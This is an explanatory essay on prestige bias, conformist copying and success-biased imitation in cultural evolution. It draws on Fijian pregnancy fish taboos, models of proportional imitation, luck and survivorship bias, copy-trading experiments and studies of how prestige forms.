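# Prestige bias and conformist copying when practices cannot be understood

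## Why people copy practices they do not understand

Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect and attend to. Conformist copying is a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority, so if 60% of people follow a practice, a learner has a more than 60% chance of adopting it. Researchers study both as part of cultural evolution, the process by which practices, skills and beliefs spread, change or disappear as people pass them on. They want to know how people end up with practices that work when hardly anyone can explain why, and when the same copying habits lead people to adopt practices that don't work. People choosing an AI system face a similar difficulty. Most cannot check how it arrives at its answers, so they go by rankings, reputation or popularity.

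On Yasawa, an island in northwest Fiji, reef fish supply most of the protein, but pregnant women do not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, asked mothers in three villages about a checklist of 17 foods, and at least 87 percent called each of these five taboo in pregnancy. Most women also brought up red snapper, which was not on the checklist. While breastfeeding, most women still avoid the eel, barracuda and rock cod, but only 52 percent call shark taboo and 30 percent turtle. At other times, most villagers eat all of these animals regularly. They prize turtle and moray eel, and the tabooed species make up about 17 percent, by weight, of the men's underwater spear-fishing catch.

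Moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper are well known for carrying ciguatera toxin. A marine microorganism that lives among seaweed on dead coral produces the toxin, which becomes more concentrated up the food chain and can reach dangerous levels in large predatory fish. Shark and turtle are less dangerous, and turtle poison seems to be a different substance that chemists have not identified. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. Their symptoms lasted about a week and included joint pain, diarrhea and a burning feeling when cool water touched the skin. The toxin can also harm a fetus and pass to an infant through breast milk.

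Henrich and Henrich used 75 women's recollections of 269 pregnancies to estimate the chance of poisoning at 7 percent a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3 percent in pregnancy and 2.7 percent during breastfeeding. These figures are consistent with the taboos protecting women, but they don't prove it. Nearly everyone keeps the taboos, so there is no group of violators to compare with, and pregnant women may eat differently for other reasons. For example, nausea puts many of them off all fish in the first three months. Yet the rate still stays below 5 percent over the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, and it is lowest among breastfeeding women, who are hungrier and report craving fish.

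The women agreed much more on what to avoid than on why. *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010) records that some expected shark to give the baby "rough skin" and moray eel to give it "smelly joints". Many said they did not know what would happen, since they had never known anyone to eat the fish while pregnant, and a few said nothing would happen. Interviewers asked every mother for actual incidents and collected a few stories, often the same ones from several people, but none for most of the tabooed species. Most women nonetheless said the community would be angry with a violator and give her a talking-to.

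A practice like this is opaque, meaning its users cannot tell, by reasoning or by watching, why it works or whether each step matters. Opacity comes in degrees. Yasawans know that some fish poison people, and they call such fish *ika gaga*. They do not count shark or turtle among them, yet pregnant women avoid both. Some people elsewhere in Fiji have more specific theories. Informants in *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* reported that one species of moray eel turns toxic when an edible sea worm is in season, and that the poison of another sits at a black spot on its backbone. People cannot check such beliefs themselves, because even in the dangerous species most fish carry little or no toxin, and only complex and often unreliable laboratory tests detect it.

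There are many other cases in food preparation. Native American cooks added lye, ash or lime to maize, which frees niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from the grain. People who live on untreated maize risk pellagra, a deficiency disease, but a cook could not learn this by watching the food cook. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment, successive participants improved a wheel without understanding it any better.

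### Learning alone and copying at random

A Yasawan woman could in principle work out which fish to avoid through individual learning, meaning her own trial, observation or reasoning, but she would have almost no chance of succeeding, and experimenting would put her baby at risk. Women in the sample had spent an average of 2.7 years of their lives pregnant. At the ordinary poisoning rate of 7 percent a year, a woman who ignored the taboos could expect about 0.19 poisonings in that time, so most women would never have a case to learn from. Those who did would still have to link one meal to a later problem in the child, which could have many other causes.

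Social learning, or acquiring a practice or belief from other people or from what they produce, takes almost no effort compared with learning alone. People turn to it more readily as learning alone gets harder. *Social Learning Strategies*, a 2018 review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants had to decide whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. They asked to see other people's answers more often when the trial was harder, when their own information had cost them more, and when they were less confident.

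The women of Yasawa learned the taboos mainly from family. When asked how they had learned them, 77 percent mentioned their mother, 61 percent a grandmother and 37 percent a mother-in-law. Only 4 percent mentioned direct experience, always alongside another source. In the neighboring villages of Teci and Dalomo, 23 percent also named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicinal plants, birth and child care, and 31 percent named elders outside the close family.

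Copying takes little effort, but in its simplest form it does not favor useful practices over useless ones. In unbiased copying, each learner picks a demonstrator (the person being copied) at random, so the probability of adopting a practice equals its share of the population. *Model 1*, a teaching simulation by the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, simulates this with *N* people and two practices. In each generation, *N* newcomers replace the old population, and each copies one random member of it. If a fraction *p* of people use a practice now, the expected fraction in the next generation is also *p*, whether the practice saves lives or wastes time.

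Random copying preserves a good practice on average but gives it no advantage over a bad one. In a small population, a good practice may not survive. The fraction of people using it, *p*, changes by chance from one generation to the next, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) in a population of *N* people. That is 5 percentage points when half of 100 people use the practice. These changes accumulate until everyone uses it or no one does, and the probability that everyone ends up using it equals its starting share. In the simulations in *Chapter 7 Multiple traits models*, which had several competing practices, 100 people and 1,000 generations, a single practice took over in almost every run. Yasawan villages are similarly small, with between 100 and 250 inhabitants.

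Henrich and Henrich point out that children who copy only their parents sometimes misremember or misunderstand, and nothing removes these mistakes unless they are harmful enough to affect who raises healthy children. Random copying does not raise a population's average welfare in the long run, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

A good practice can spread when learners even slightly prefer to copy the people who use it. Suppose users of the practice are 10 percent more likely than others to attract a learner. The ratio of users to non-users then grows by a tenth with every round of copying, and the practice spreads from 10 percent of the population to 90 percent in about 46 rounds. Henrich and Henrich apply the idea to diet. They imagine an environment with 20 foods, ten worth eating and ten worth avoiding. Each good choice makes a person slightly healthier and more successful, and so slightly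 more likely to be copied, while each bad choice does the reverse. Over generations the population moves toward eating all ten good foods and avoiding all ten bad ones, although no one has worked out which foods matter. This result depends on the assumption that the effects of diet influence, at least slightly, whom people choose to copy.

Not everyone has to be selective about whom they copy. If most people copy their family and only a small fraction later correct what they learned by looking to better demonstrators, that fraction can keep the whole population near the best set of practices. In the Henriches' interpretation of the Yasawan pattern, mothers and grandmothers pass on the taboos, and wise women and elders limit the errors.

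This interpretation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from two villages. In the third, Bukama, no woman mentioned wise women and only 8 percent mentioned elders. About three quarters of Bukama's adults work at a luxury resort that opened in 1992, and the Henriches suggest that people there now earn respect through success in business instead of traditional knowledge. If so, Bukama's taboos should drift away from the current consensus over the next few generations. They had not done so at the time of the study, when octopus was the only food on which the three villages differed.

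### Whom to copy

Research on copying rules focuses on how learners choose, and under each of the main rules they choose using information about the people they could copy.

In success-biased copying, the learner copies whoever gets better results, such as the hunter who brings back more meat or the farmer with the heavier harvest. This is the most direct rule, but good results do not show what caused them. Henrich and Henrich imagine a learner who watches the best local hunter and cannot tell whether he succeeds because of how he makes his arrows, his early rising, his taste for carrots or his prayers before the hunt. If none of these is very burdensome, it makes sense to copy them all. In experiments, children who are unsure how to solve a hard task similarly copy even the demonstrator's actions that contribute nothing.

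When the results of a practice are hard to see, as they can be with medicinal plants, a learner can look at whom other people defer to. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, through attention, respect and copying, whereas dominance is rank taken by threat. Prestige-biased copying means preferring to copy prestigious people, on the assumption that their admirers have noticed some skill.

In conformist transmission, learners adopt the most common practice with a probability greater than its share of the population. If 60 percent of a village avoids octopus, an unbiased learner, who copies a villager at random, has a 60 percent chance of avoiding it too. A conformist has a higher chance, perhaps 70 percent. Conformist copying therefore tends to enlarge a majority, while unbiased copying changes its size only by chance.

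All of this assumes that demonstrators believe what they say, which a learner may want to check. A credibility-enhancing display, or CRED, is an action that would go against the interests of someone who did not hold the belief they profess. A hungry breastfeeding woman who warns against eating moray eel and then leaves it on her plate gives better evidence that she believes the warning than one who only gives it.

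The mathematical treatment of such rules goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). The book has separate chapters on copying that depends on how common a practice is and on "indirect bias", in which learners adopt a practice because of some other feature of the person who has it. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White added an account of where prestige comes from in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). In their view, learners flatter and defer to skilled people in exchange for the chance to watch them closely, and newcomers then use this deference to decide whom to watch. The biologist Kevin Laland, later a co-author of the review by Kendal and colleagues, introduced the label "social learning strategies" in 2004.

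Although these rules are called strategies, people can follow them without deliberating or knowing it, and they rarely follow just one. Kendal and colleagues regard the rules as tendencies that vary with age, task and circumstance, and cite a study that found nine in use at once in a group of adults.

### Two tests for a copying rule

Learners who cannot tell whether a practice works can use prestige bias or conformist copying to answer an easier question instead. Whether this substitution works well depends on two things.

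Copying admired people is no better than copying at random if they know no more than anyone else. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, stress that prestige has to go with actual success for this kind of copying to work, and they find the Fijian evidence incomplete on this point. Older women and women reputed to know about plants were more likely to count as wise women, but researchers measured that knowledge by asking villagers who knew most, and no one tested the wise women themselves. The list of taboos is better evidence because it closely matches the toxicology.

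The taboos don't match toxicity perfectly, since 37 percent of women also avoided octopus in pregnancy and about a fifth avoided freshwater eel, which is not toxic. People can learn a mistaken ban the same way they learn a sound one. WSU News' *Culture affects food aversions of pregnant women* reports that pregnant women in villages in Tamil Nadu, India, avoid fruit more than any other food, largely because of a belief, often learned from others, that mangoes, papaya and black grapes cause miscarriage. No toxin comparable to ciguatera explains why they avoid these fruits.

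The other test is whether a cue stays informative once everyone relies on it, because widespread use can make it less reliable. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. Kendal and colleagues suggest that cascades may lie behind market crashes, panics in crowds and the survival of fake medical treatments. Prestige can become less informative in the same way, because people pay attention to those who already receive it. When the Henriches' team asked everyone over the age of seven in Teci and Dalomo to name the wise women, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else. All 60 people may have seen what she could do, or a few may have seen it and the rest only heard of her.

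## Copying the successful, and the problem of luck

In success-biased copying, a learner sees someone else's result, compares it with her own, and either adopts that person's practice or keeps her own. The further ahead the other person is, the more likely she is to switch.

Suppose every farmer in a village plants with technique A or technique B, and after each harvest visits one other farmer at random. If a fraction *p* of farmers use A, then B farmers visiting A farmers make up a fraction *p*(1 − *p*) of all visits, and A farmers visiting B farmers make up the same fraction. In both cases the visitor switches only if the host harvested more, with a probability equal to the difference in their harvests times a constant *c*, the strength of copying. Some visitors switch to A and others to B. On average, the gap between these two flows changes A's share in each round by

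Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *c* × (average yield of A − average yield of B)

Suppose A yields 10 sacks on average and B yields 9, and single harvests of each have a standard deviation of 3. Practically all harvests then fall between 0 and 20 sacks, so *c* can be 1/20 without any probability exceeding 1. When half the village uses A, A's share grows by 1.25 percentage points a round. It takes about 88 rounds to go from 10 percent of the village to 90 percent. Growth is slow when A is rare or nearly universal, because few visits then bring together users of different techniques. If nobody uses A, copying cannot introduce it.

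As in the Henriches' example of the 20 foods, the better technique spreads without anyone knowing why it is better, because a harvest reflects all of a technique's effects. But the harvest also depends on other things, so if technique A's users happen to own better soil, A spreads even if it is no better.

*Model 19*, another of Mesoudi's teaching simulations, shows how well this kind of copying can work when learners recognize good results without error. About 49 percent of one generation had the better of two behaviors. Among newcomers who copied one random person, 48 percent ended up with it, compared with 86 percent of those who looked at three random people and took the better behavior if any of the three had it.

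### How readily to switch

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), the economist Karl Schlag asked what rule people should follow if they remember only the latest round, see one other person's result and know nothing else about the options. He required that the rule never lower a learner's expected result, whatever the options yield. Very few rules meet this requirement. Under those that do, a learner switches only to an option she has seen someone else use, and when two people observe each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching is proportional to the difference in their results.

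The villagers use proportional imitation, the best rule of this kind. They never copy anyone who did worse, and they copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the difference divided by the largest difference possible. If the largest possible difference is 20 sacks, a visitor copies a host who harvested 4 more sacks one time in five. Luck exaggerates some differences and shrinks or reverses others, but because the probability increases in proportion to the difference, these errors cancel out over many visits.

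Copying anyone who did better ignores how much better they did. Suppose a safe technique always yields 4 sacks, while a risky one yields nothing in 60 percent of seasons and 20 sacks in the rest. The risky technique averages 8 sacks, but the safe one yields more in 60 percent of comparisons, so the whole village eventually uses it. Under proportional imitation, the chance of switching depends on the size of the difference. A farmer with 4 sacks who sees a harvest of 20 switches with a probability of 80 percent, while a farmer with nothing who sees 4 sacks switches with a probability of only 20 percent, so the risky technique gains more users than it loses.

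The simple rule can also favor techniques with hidden dangers. A technique that yields 11 sacks in four seasons out of five and nothing in the fifth averages 8.8, but in 80 percent of seasons it yields more than a technique that always produces 10.

But when luck affects both techniques in the same way, the simple rule works and is much faster. In the village with averages of 10 and 9, A would go from 10 percent to 90 percent in about 24 rounds instead of 88. Proportional imitation is a cautious choice for people who do not know what kind of luck they face. It also requires them to know the best and worst possible results, which is hard in fields like music or investing, where results have no obvious ceiling.

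Schlag found another rule that does equally well on average and does not require seeing anyone else's harvest. The worse a farmer's own season was, the more likely she is to copy whatever the host is doing. Users of a poor technique have more bad seasons, so they abandon it more often. The drawback is that farmers switch back and forth more.

### One harvest is weak evidence

An individual farmer can easily choose wrongly. One A harvest exceeds one B harvest by an average of 1 sack, but the standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so A comes out ahead only about 59 percent of the time. If the farmers compare ten-season averages, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 and A comes out ahead about 77 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take about 49 seasons, which is most of a working life. These figures assume the farmers' luck is independent. If the same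 drought hits both fields, its effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

A large village does better than its individual farmers because their errors run in both directions and mostly cancel out. If everyone copies the same star farmer, the errors no longer cancel, and the village also adopts practices that only looked good because that farmer was lucky.

### Why the best result can mislead

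Suppose technique B still averages 9 sacks but has a standard deviation of 6, while A still averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Yields are counted net of costs, so they can fall below zero in a bad season. Fifty farmers use each technique. In one-to-one comparisons, the A farmer harvests more than the B farmer about 56 percent of the time. But the best harvest among the hundred farmers belongs to a B farmer about 98 percent of the time. Even if only ten of the hundred use B, one of those ten has the best harvest more than half the time.

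The organizational theorist James March applied this idea to competing firms in 1991. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains that the more competitors there are, the more likely the winner is to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Firms with poor prospects then have a reason to gamble, since they could not come first any other way.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that top performers can be less skilled, on average, than the people just below them. In their model, a person's results depend on skill and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. People differ less in skill than in the strength of this feedback. Extreme success therefore mainly indicates strong feedback, which can turn a little early luck into a huge lead.

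A simpler calculation shows why extreme results can be a sign of unreliability. Suppose skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of all people and 3 for the other half. An observer sees only the total of skill and luck. Someone who scores 2 could plausibly come from either group, and the best estimate of their skill is about 0.78. Someone who scores 4 almost certainly comes from the noisier group, and the best estimate of their skill is only 0.43. The higher score leads to a lower estimate because some people's results are much noisier than others'. If everyone faced the same bell-shaped noise, the best estimate of skill would always rise with the score, though by less than the score itself.

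Liu and Tsay illustrate the pattern with 8,297 acts that appeared on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. This suggests that a record label looking for future hits could do better with the second tier. It doesn't show that the biggest stars are less talented, because chart position is a poor measure of talent.

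### Experiments on copying lucky people

People tend to copy the lucky, even when they could learn something more useful. *Imitation and Luck* (Offerman and Schotter, 2007) describes experiments in which participants made a risky decision after looking at earlier participants who had faced the same problem. The experimenters ranked these earlier participants by success, which depended partly on luck. Participants could have used the list to gather information and solve the problem for themselves, but most looked up lucky risk-takers and imitated them.

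Their second experiment used a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value. In the usual version, the company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller, who knows its value and accepts only bids that cover it. The seller thus accepts mostly when the company is worth little. If all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, a successful bid of 60 buys a company worth, on average, 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer. Every bid loses money on average, a problem economists call the winner's curse, but some high bidders get a valuable company and rise to the top of the ranking. Copying them made the winner's curse worse. In a version where people tend to bid too little, copying top-ranked high bidders improved people's bids. *Imitation and luck* (2009), the later journal version, notes that imitating the best was not optimal in any of the tasks.

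Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, studied gambles in which skill plays no part. One example is a choice between a certain $1.10 and a coin flip for $2 or nothing. Someone who takes the safe option six times earns $6.60, while someone who flips six times averages $6 but has about a 34 percent chance of earning more than $6.60. In a large group, the top earner will probably have taken more risks than average. In their first experiment, with 96 people, seeing a successful example led participants to take more risks and earn less. In two more, with 208 and 381 people, participants chose to look at the most successful examples far more than the least successful, and then imitated them, even when they were free to look at anyone or no one.

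Copy trading platforms such as eToro rank investors by their returns and let users automatically repeat another investor's trades. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested the idea on 176 students in Heidelberg. The students first chose among simple lotteries, to measure their appetite for risk. They then chose one of four assets, from completely safe to very risky, and decided when to sell it. Before choosing, they could run as many simulations of the risky assets as they liked. Their lottery choices predicted that only 3 students would want the riskiest asset.

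In a second round, 80 students repeated the task with no new information, and 32.5 percent chose the riskiest asset. Another 48 first saw a list of the first group's earlier choices and profits, ranked from highest profit to lowest, and 47.9 percent chose the riskiest asset. The last 48 saw the same list and could also copy someone on it, and 65 percent either chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had held it. Of the 17 who copied, 12 picked the top earner.

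Part of the problem may be that students stopped reading too soon, since 29 percent of those who could copy looked only at the top five results. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because students who saw the list without a copy button still took more risk than the first group, even though only 4 percent of them stopped at the top five and more than half looked at the very bottom.

It is harder to say how much the copying hurt anyone. The group that could copy earned the most on average, mainly because its top earner unexpectedly switched to a low-risk asset that did well. Apesteguia and colleagues reasonably treat this as luck and judge the choices by the risks people knowingly took. But their measure of people's preferences is not very stable. The share of the first group choosing the riskiest asset rose from 15 percent in the first round to 32.5 percent in the second, even though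 that group had no list to look at. Seeing other people's results also does not always encourage risk. Apesteguia and colleagues cite an earlier experimental market in which traders who could observe one another ended up with safer portfolios.

Apesteguia and colleagues collected data from four real trading platforms in May 2018 and found that the top 5 percent of copied traders accounted for between 61 and 93 percent of all copying relationships. They also cite an analysis of eToro trades in which copied trades were more likely than ordinary ones to make a profit. But the copied trades earned less when they succeeded and typically lost more when they failed, which an investor who counts only wins would miss.

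### Failures that nobody sees

The farmers in the village could at least visit someone with a bad harvest. But often the people who failed have left, and a learner sees only those who remain, a problem called survivorship bias.

The riskiest asset in the copy-trading experiment shows how large the bias can be. According to the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), its price starts at 100, and in each of 40 periods there is a 4 percent chance that it crashes to 50 and stays there. Otherwise it is equally likely to rise by 10 percent or fall by 3 percent. About 20 percent of investors who hold to the end avoid a crash, and their holdings are worth almost 400 on average. Someone who saw only these investors would think the asset nearly quadruples an investor's money. With the crashes included, the average is about 118, slightly less than the 122 expected from the second-safest asset.

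Van Tilburg and Mahadevan describe a 1997 UK National Lottery advertisement that followed a winner and showed none of the people who had lost. They suggest that the career of Steve Jobs, who did not finish university, may similarly tempt some people to skip a degree, although graduates earn far more on average.

Survivors can also seem to have learned more than they did. A firm's risk of failure rises in its early years and then falls, which looks as if the remaining firms have learned from experience. Liu and Tsay point out that chance alone can produce this pattern. If a firm's resources rise and fall at random and it closes when they run out, unlucky firms disappear early and lucky ones build up reserves. An old firm's advice may then be no more useful than a young one's. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of those who survive repeated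 selection can also rise at first and later fall, even when skilled people take the same amount of risk as others.

### What a copier can do

Averaging over time helps, but it is slow, and old results become less useful if conditions change. A learner can often do better by looking at more people. In the village where B is the riskier technique, a farmer could compare the average harvest of all fifty A farmers with that of all fifty B farmers. After a single season, this comparison would correctly favor A about 85 percent of the time. The largest of the same hundred harvests would belong to a B farmer 98 percent of the time, so a farmer who copied the top result would usually choose the wrong technique.

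The median, or typical result, is useful when a few enormous successes dominate the average. Most people who held the riskiest asset to the end would finish with 50, half of what they started with, which matters a lot to someone who can invest only once. But the median can understate a practice's value. The technique that yields 20 sacks in 40 percent of seasons has a median yield of zero, yet it is the better choice for a farmer who can store grain or share it with neighbors.

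Outliers deserve less weight, but not zero. In a later paper, *Which One Should I Imitate?*, Schlag (1999) found that someone who observes several people and follows the best rule will sometimes copy the second most successful, though less often than the most successful, and will sometimes make no change.

None of these methods corrects for failures that are missing from the record. A learner who wants to correct for them has to find out how many people took up the practice. If 100 people took it up and only 20 are still around to describe it, the comparison should include the other 80.

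## How prestige forms and when it carries information

Success is sometimes too hard to observe for learners to judge directly whom to copy. Even the best hunters of large game can go a long time without a kill, so a newcomer would need a long record to rank them. The newcomer can much more quickly notice whose company and advice the other hunters seek. Whether this shortcut works depends on how people gained the respect of others.

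### Paying for access

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White explain deference as something people give skilled individuals in exchange for the chance to learn from them. It includes respect, unrequested help and exemptions from some social obligations. Chimpanzees defer to stronger animals under threat of attack and avoid them when they can, whereas people seek out those they admire and watch them for long periods.

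Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, sets out their argument before criticizing it. Some learners can already tell roughly who is skilled, and they benefit from copying those people. But a learner who cannot tell which of a hunter's habits matter must spend a lot of time near him, and the hunter can refuse anyone who does not defer. The most skilled people therefore end up with the most followers, and later learners can judge by the number of followers instead of assessing skill themselves. Skilled people who want followers also have to compete for them, which may explain why many are modest and approachable.

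There is little direct evidence for this exchange. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a study of student research groups in which members who thought they had little expertise gave more help to those they considered experts. Groups in which the experts returned the help did better. But they found no research on whether people seek out prestigious individuals to learn from them. Ethnographies seldom describe people preferring to copy prestigious individuals, though this may be because earlier anthropologists were not interested in the question.

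They also point out a weakness in the argument. If many people defer to the same hunter, each gets very little of his time, so deferring to the most admired person may not be worthwhile. This problem matters less to someone who can learn from a distance and uses the crowd only to decide whom to watch.

### Signs of skill

Jiménez and Mesoudi distinguish two kinds of cue. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as age, confidence, job title, wealth, clothing or generosity. Second-order cues come from how other people treat the demonstrator, including whether they watch, consult or copy that person.

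Confidence is easy to fake, and groups tend to give confident people higher rank whether or not they know more. Generosity is harder to fake because a person needs something to give away, though heirs can be generous without being skilled. Age is also hard to fake, but it is a weak sign of competence when skills go out of date quickly. The effect of other first-order cues depends on the audience. A suit may impress people in an office but put people off at a punk concert.

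Second-order cues are harder to fake because other people produce them, and they change as those people learn more. Even young children respond to them. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults who differed only in that bystanders watched one and ignored the other. The children's odds of learning from the watched adult were more than twice their odds of learning from the ignored one.

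However, how much a newcomer can learn from the size of an audience depends on why its members joined. Suppose one of two healers is better, and each villager who compares them has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one. If ten villagers judge independently and all choose the same healer, the probability that she is the better one is about 98 percent. If the first villager judges and the other nine copy that choice, the probability is still only 60 percent, even though a newcomer sees ten followers in both cases.

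### How a small lead grows

Because followers attract more followers, a prestige ranking can form even when there is no skill to detect. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, simulated 400 people at random locations on a surface. Each person starts with a belief that has no effect on anyone's welfare. In every round, people occasionally invent a new belief, but usually they defer to someone and copy theirs. Being copied adds to a person's prestige, which fades over time. The chance that an observer defers to a particular person is proportional to

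*w* = (1 + *P*)ˢ × *e*⁻ᵈᴰ

Here *P* is the person's prestige, *D* is the distance between that person and the observer, and *d* is how sharply influence falls with distance. Distance can also stand for other barriers, such as not being related. The exponent *s* is prestige sensitivity. If *s* is 0, observers ignore prestige. If *s* is 1, a person's weight grows in proportion to prestige, and if *s* is greater than 1, it grows more than proportionally.

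In a simplified example without distance or the added 1, two people hold 60 and 40 percent of the prestige. If *s* is 2, they can expect to receive deference in the ratio 0.6² to 0.4², or 69 percent to 31 percent. If those shares become their new prestige, the leader can expect 84 percent in the next round and 96 percent in the one after. If *s* is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 55 percent against 45 in a single round.

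In the full model, the tipping point is slightly above 1. At the fading rate that Morgan and colleagues report, people lose about 18 percent of their prestige each round. The average person is copied about once a round, so their prestige settles at about 5.5. Someone with 10 percent more prestige must be copied 10 percent more often to keep that lead, but their value of 1 + *P* is only about 8.5 percent above average because of the added 1. A small lead therefore grows only if *s* is above about 1.2.

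The simulations match this calculation. When distance mattered little, influence changed abruptly from fairly equal to very unequal once *s* passed about 1.25. This threshold is approximate because the simulations tested values of *s* half a point apart. When distance did not matter at all, everyone deferred to one person when *s* was 1.5 or higher. A stronger distance effect made the change more gradual. It gave people with many close neighbors an advantage when *s* was low, and it kept leaders from influencing the whole population when *s* was high.

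Nobody in this model knows more than anyone else. People gain large followings by chance or, when distance matters, by living in a crowded area, so an observer who took the size of a following as evidence of skill would be wrong.

### Testing sensitivity in people

To measure *s* in real people, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 participants online, in 80 groups of 10. On each trial, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which color was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and they were right about 65 percent of the time. They first completed 10 trials alone. On each of the next 40, they gave their own answer and then had to choose a group member, whose answer became their final one. They earned a bonus for each correct answer, both their own and the copied one.

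Before choosing, participants saw a table of how many times each group member had been copied and how accurate that member's own recent answers were. The accuracy figures covered the latest trial in some groups and the latest 3, 5 or 10 trials in others. Some participants dropped out or responded too slowly, which left 20,035 choices by 638 people for the analysis.

The estimated exponent for sensitivity to prestige was 2.76 (95 percent interval 2.61 to 2.91), so a person copied twice as often as another has about 6.8 times as much prestige-based influence. Participants were even more sensitive to accuracy, with an exponent of about 22. A member who got 8 of the last 10 answers right would have about 20 times as much accuracy-based influence as one who got 7.

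Influence became quite unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same prestige and 1 when one person has all of it, averaged 0.47 across groups. This was lower than in the simulations with similar sensitivity, partly because participants could also see who was accurate. Forty trials may also have been too few for inequality to reach its peak.

People relied less on prestige when the accuracy figures covered more trials. With one trial, prestige had 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy in their choices. The ratio fell to 0.70 with three trials, 0.41 with five and 0.40 with ten.

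People relied on prestige most when it was least informative. In the groups with one-trial figures, a participant whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the group average had only about 8 percent more prestige, and the data are compatible with no relationship. Several participants with poor accuracy became quite prestigious. In the groups with ten-trial figures, the same difference in accuracy went with about 51 percent more prestige.

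Prestige was uninformative in the first case because it came from earlier choices based on equally poor information. If one member is right 75 percent of the time and another 55 percent, the better member is ahead after a single trial 34 percent of the time, the worse one is ahead 14 percent of the time, and otherwise they tie. After ten trials, the better member is ahead 77 percent of the time. When the accuracy figures don't distinguish members, more choices depend on the copy counts, and an early lead gained by luck can grow.

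Participants may still have chosen well, since they had to copy someone and a weak cue can be the best one available. Morgan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the tendency to use each cue evolved over 5,000 generations. Prestige sensitivity settled at around 3, close to the value they had measured in people. The simulated learners gave prestige more weight than accuracy in all four conditions, including the three in which real participants did the opposite.

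The simulation favored prestige in some ways, though. Most simulated learners had between a 20 and an 80 percent chance of solving a trial, so their abilities differed widely. Prestige came only from being copied, whereas in ordinary life irrelevant things can add to it. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this is why real participants trusted prestige less.

The experiment was also unfavorable to prestige because all ten members saw the same accuracy figures, so the copy counts could combine information from different trials but not from different observers. In a village, one person might see a hunter succeed and another might see him fail a week later. If they form their opinions separately, the hunter's reputation can reflect more hunts than any one person has seen.

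Morgan and colleagues conclude that prestige is probably most useful when people can judge skill, but only imperfectly. If they can measure skill well, they gain little from also considering prestige, and if they can hardly detect skill, they cannot build reputations that reflect it.

### When people know where prestige came from

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested whether people care what a person's prestige is based on. In 30 groups, 269 participants took a 100-question quiz on geography, art, languages and weights. For each question, they could answer it themselves or choose "Ask Someone Else" and use that person's answer.

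In the first 40 questions, participants in some groups could see the others' scores when deciding whom to ask for help, while those in the control groups saw only random ID numbers. The researchers counted how often each person was copied in this round. These counts reflected quiz scores in the groups that could see them, but almost nothing in the control groups. In the remaining 60 questions, participants who asked for help in the control groups and in half of the other groups could look at either the counts or the ID numbers.

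Brand and colleagues estimate that when the counts reflected scores, participants chose to see them about 96 percent of the time. Participants then nearly always copied the most-copied person available. In the remaining groups, which could see scores instead of ID numbers, most people preferred the scores. In the control groups, people chose the counts an estimated 83 percent of the time, with an interval from about 45 to 97 percent. Brand and colleagues reasonably call this weak evidence of a preference. But it is also weak evidence that people ignored the uninformative counts, so the experiment supports the use of well-founded prestige more strongly than it supports the rejection of unfounded prestige.

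Early information had a large effect on who became prestigious. Someone was copied more than ten times in 16 of the 20 groups where people had seen scores, but in only 2 of the 10 control groups. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90 percent, all happened to be in control groups, and their groupmates copied them two, three and five times.

Prestige did not clearly improve performance. Average scores were 69.7 percent in the groups with useful counts and 66.9 percent in the control groups, a difference that chance could explain. One reason may be that people seldom asked for help, even when they had useful information about whom to ask. Of the 225 participants who finished, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions. In the groups where people had seen scores, those who copied more tended to score higher.

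### How prestige affects practices

Copying popular people also affects which practices survive. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modeled a population in which newcomers take turns choosing a demonstrator. Each newcomer gives weight α to a demonstrator's success and weight 1 − α to the number of earlier newcomers who chose that demonstrator. The process is like drawing colored balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same color, so early choices change the odds for all later ones.

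If newcomers considered only earlier choices, every demonstrator would have the same expected number of followers at the start, even though the final numbers would be very unequal. Prestige in this model therefore magnifies chance without favoring good practices over bad ones. Egozi and Ram show that a population of *N* people behaves roughly like a population of α*N* + (1 − α) people who copy without bias. If α is 0.01, a town of 1,000 people behaves like one of 11. When half the town uses a practice, the random change from one generation to the next has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.6 under unbiased copying.

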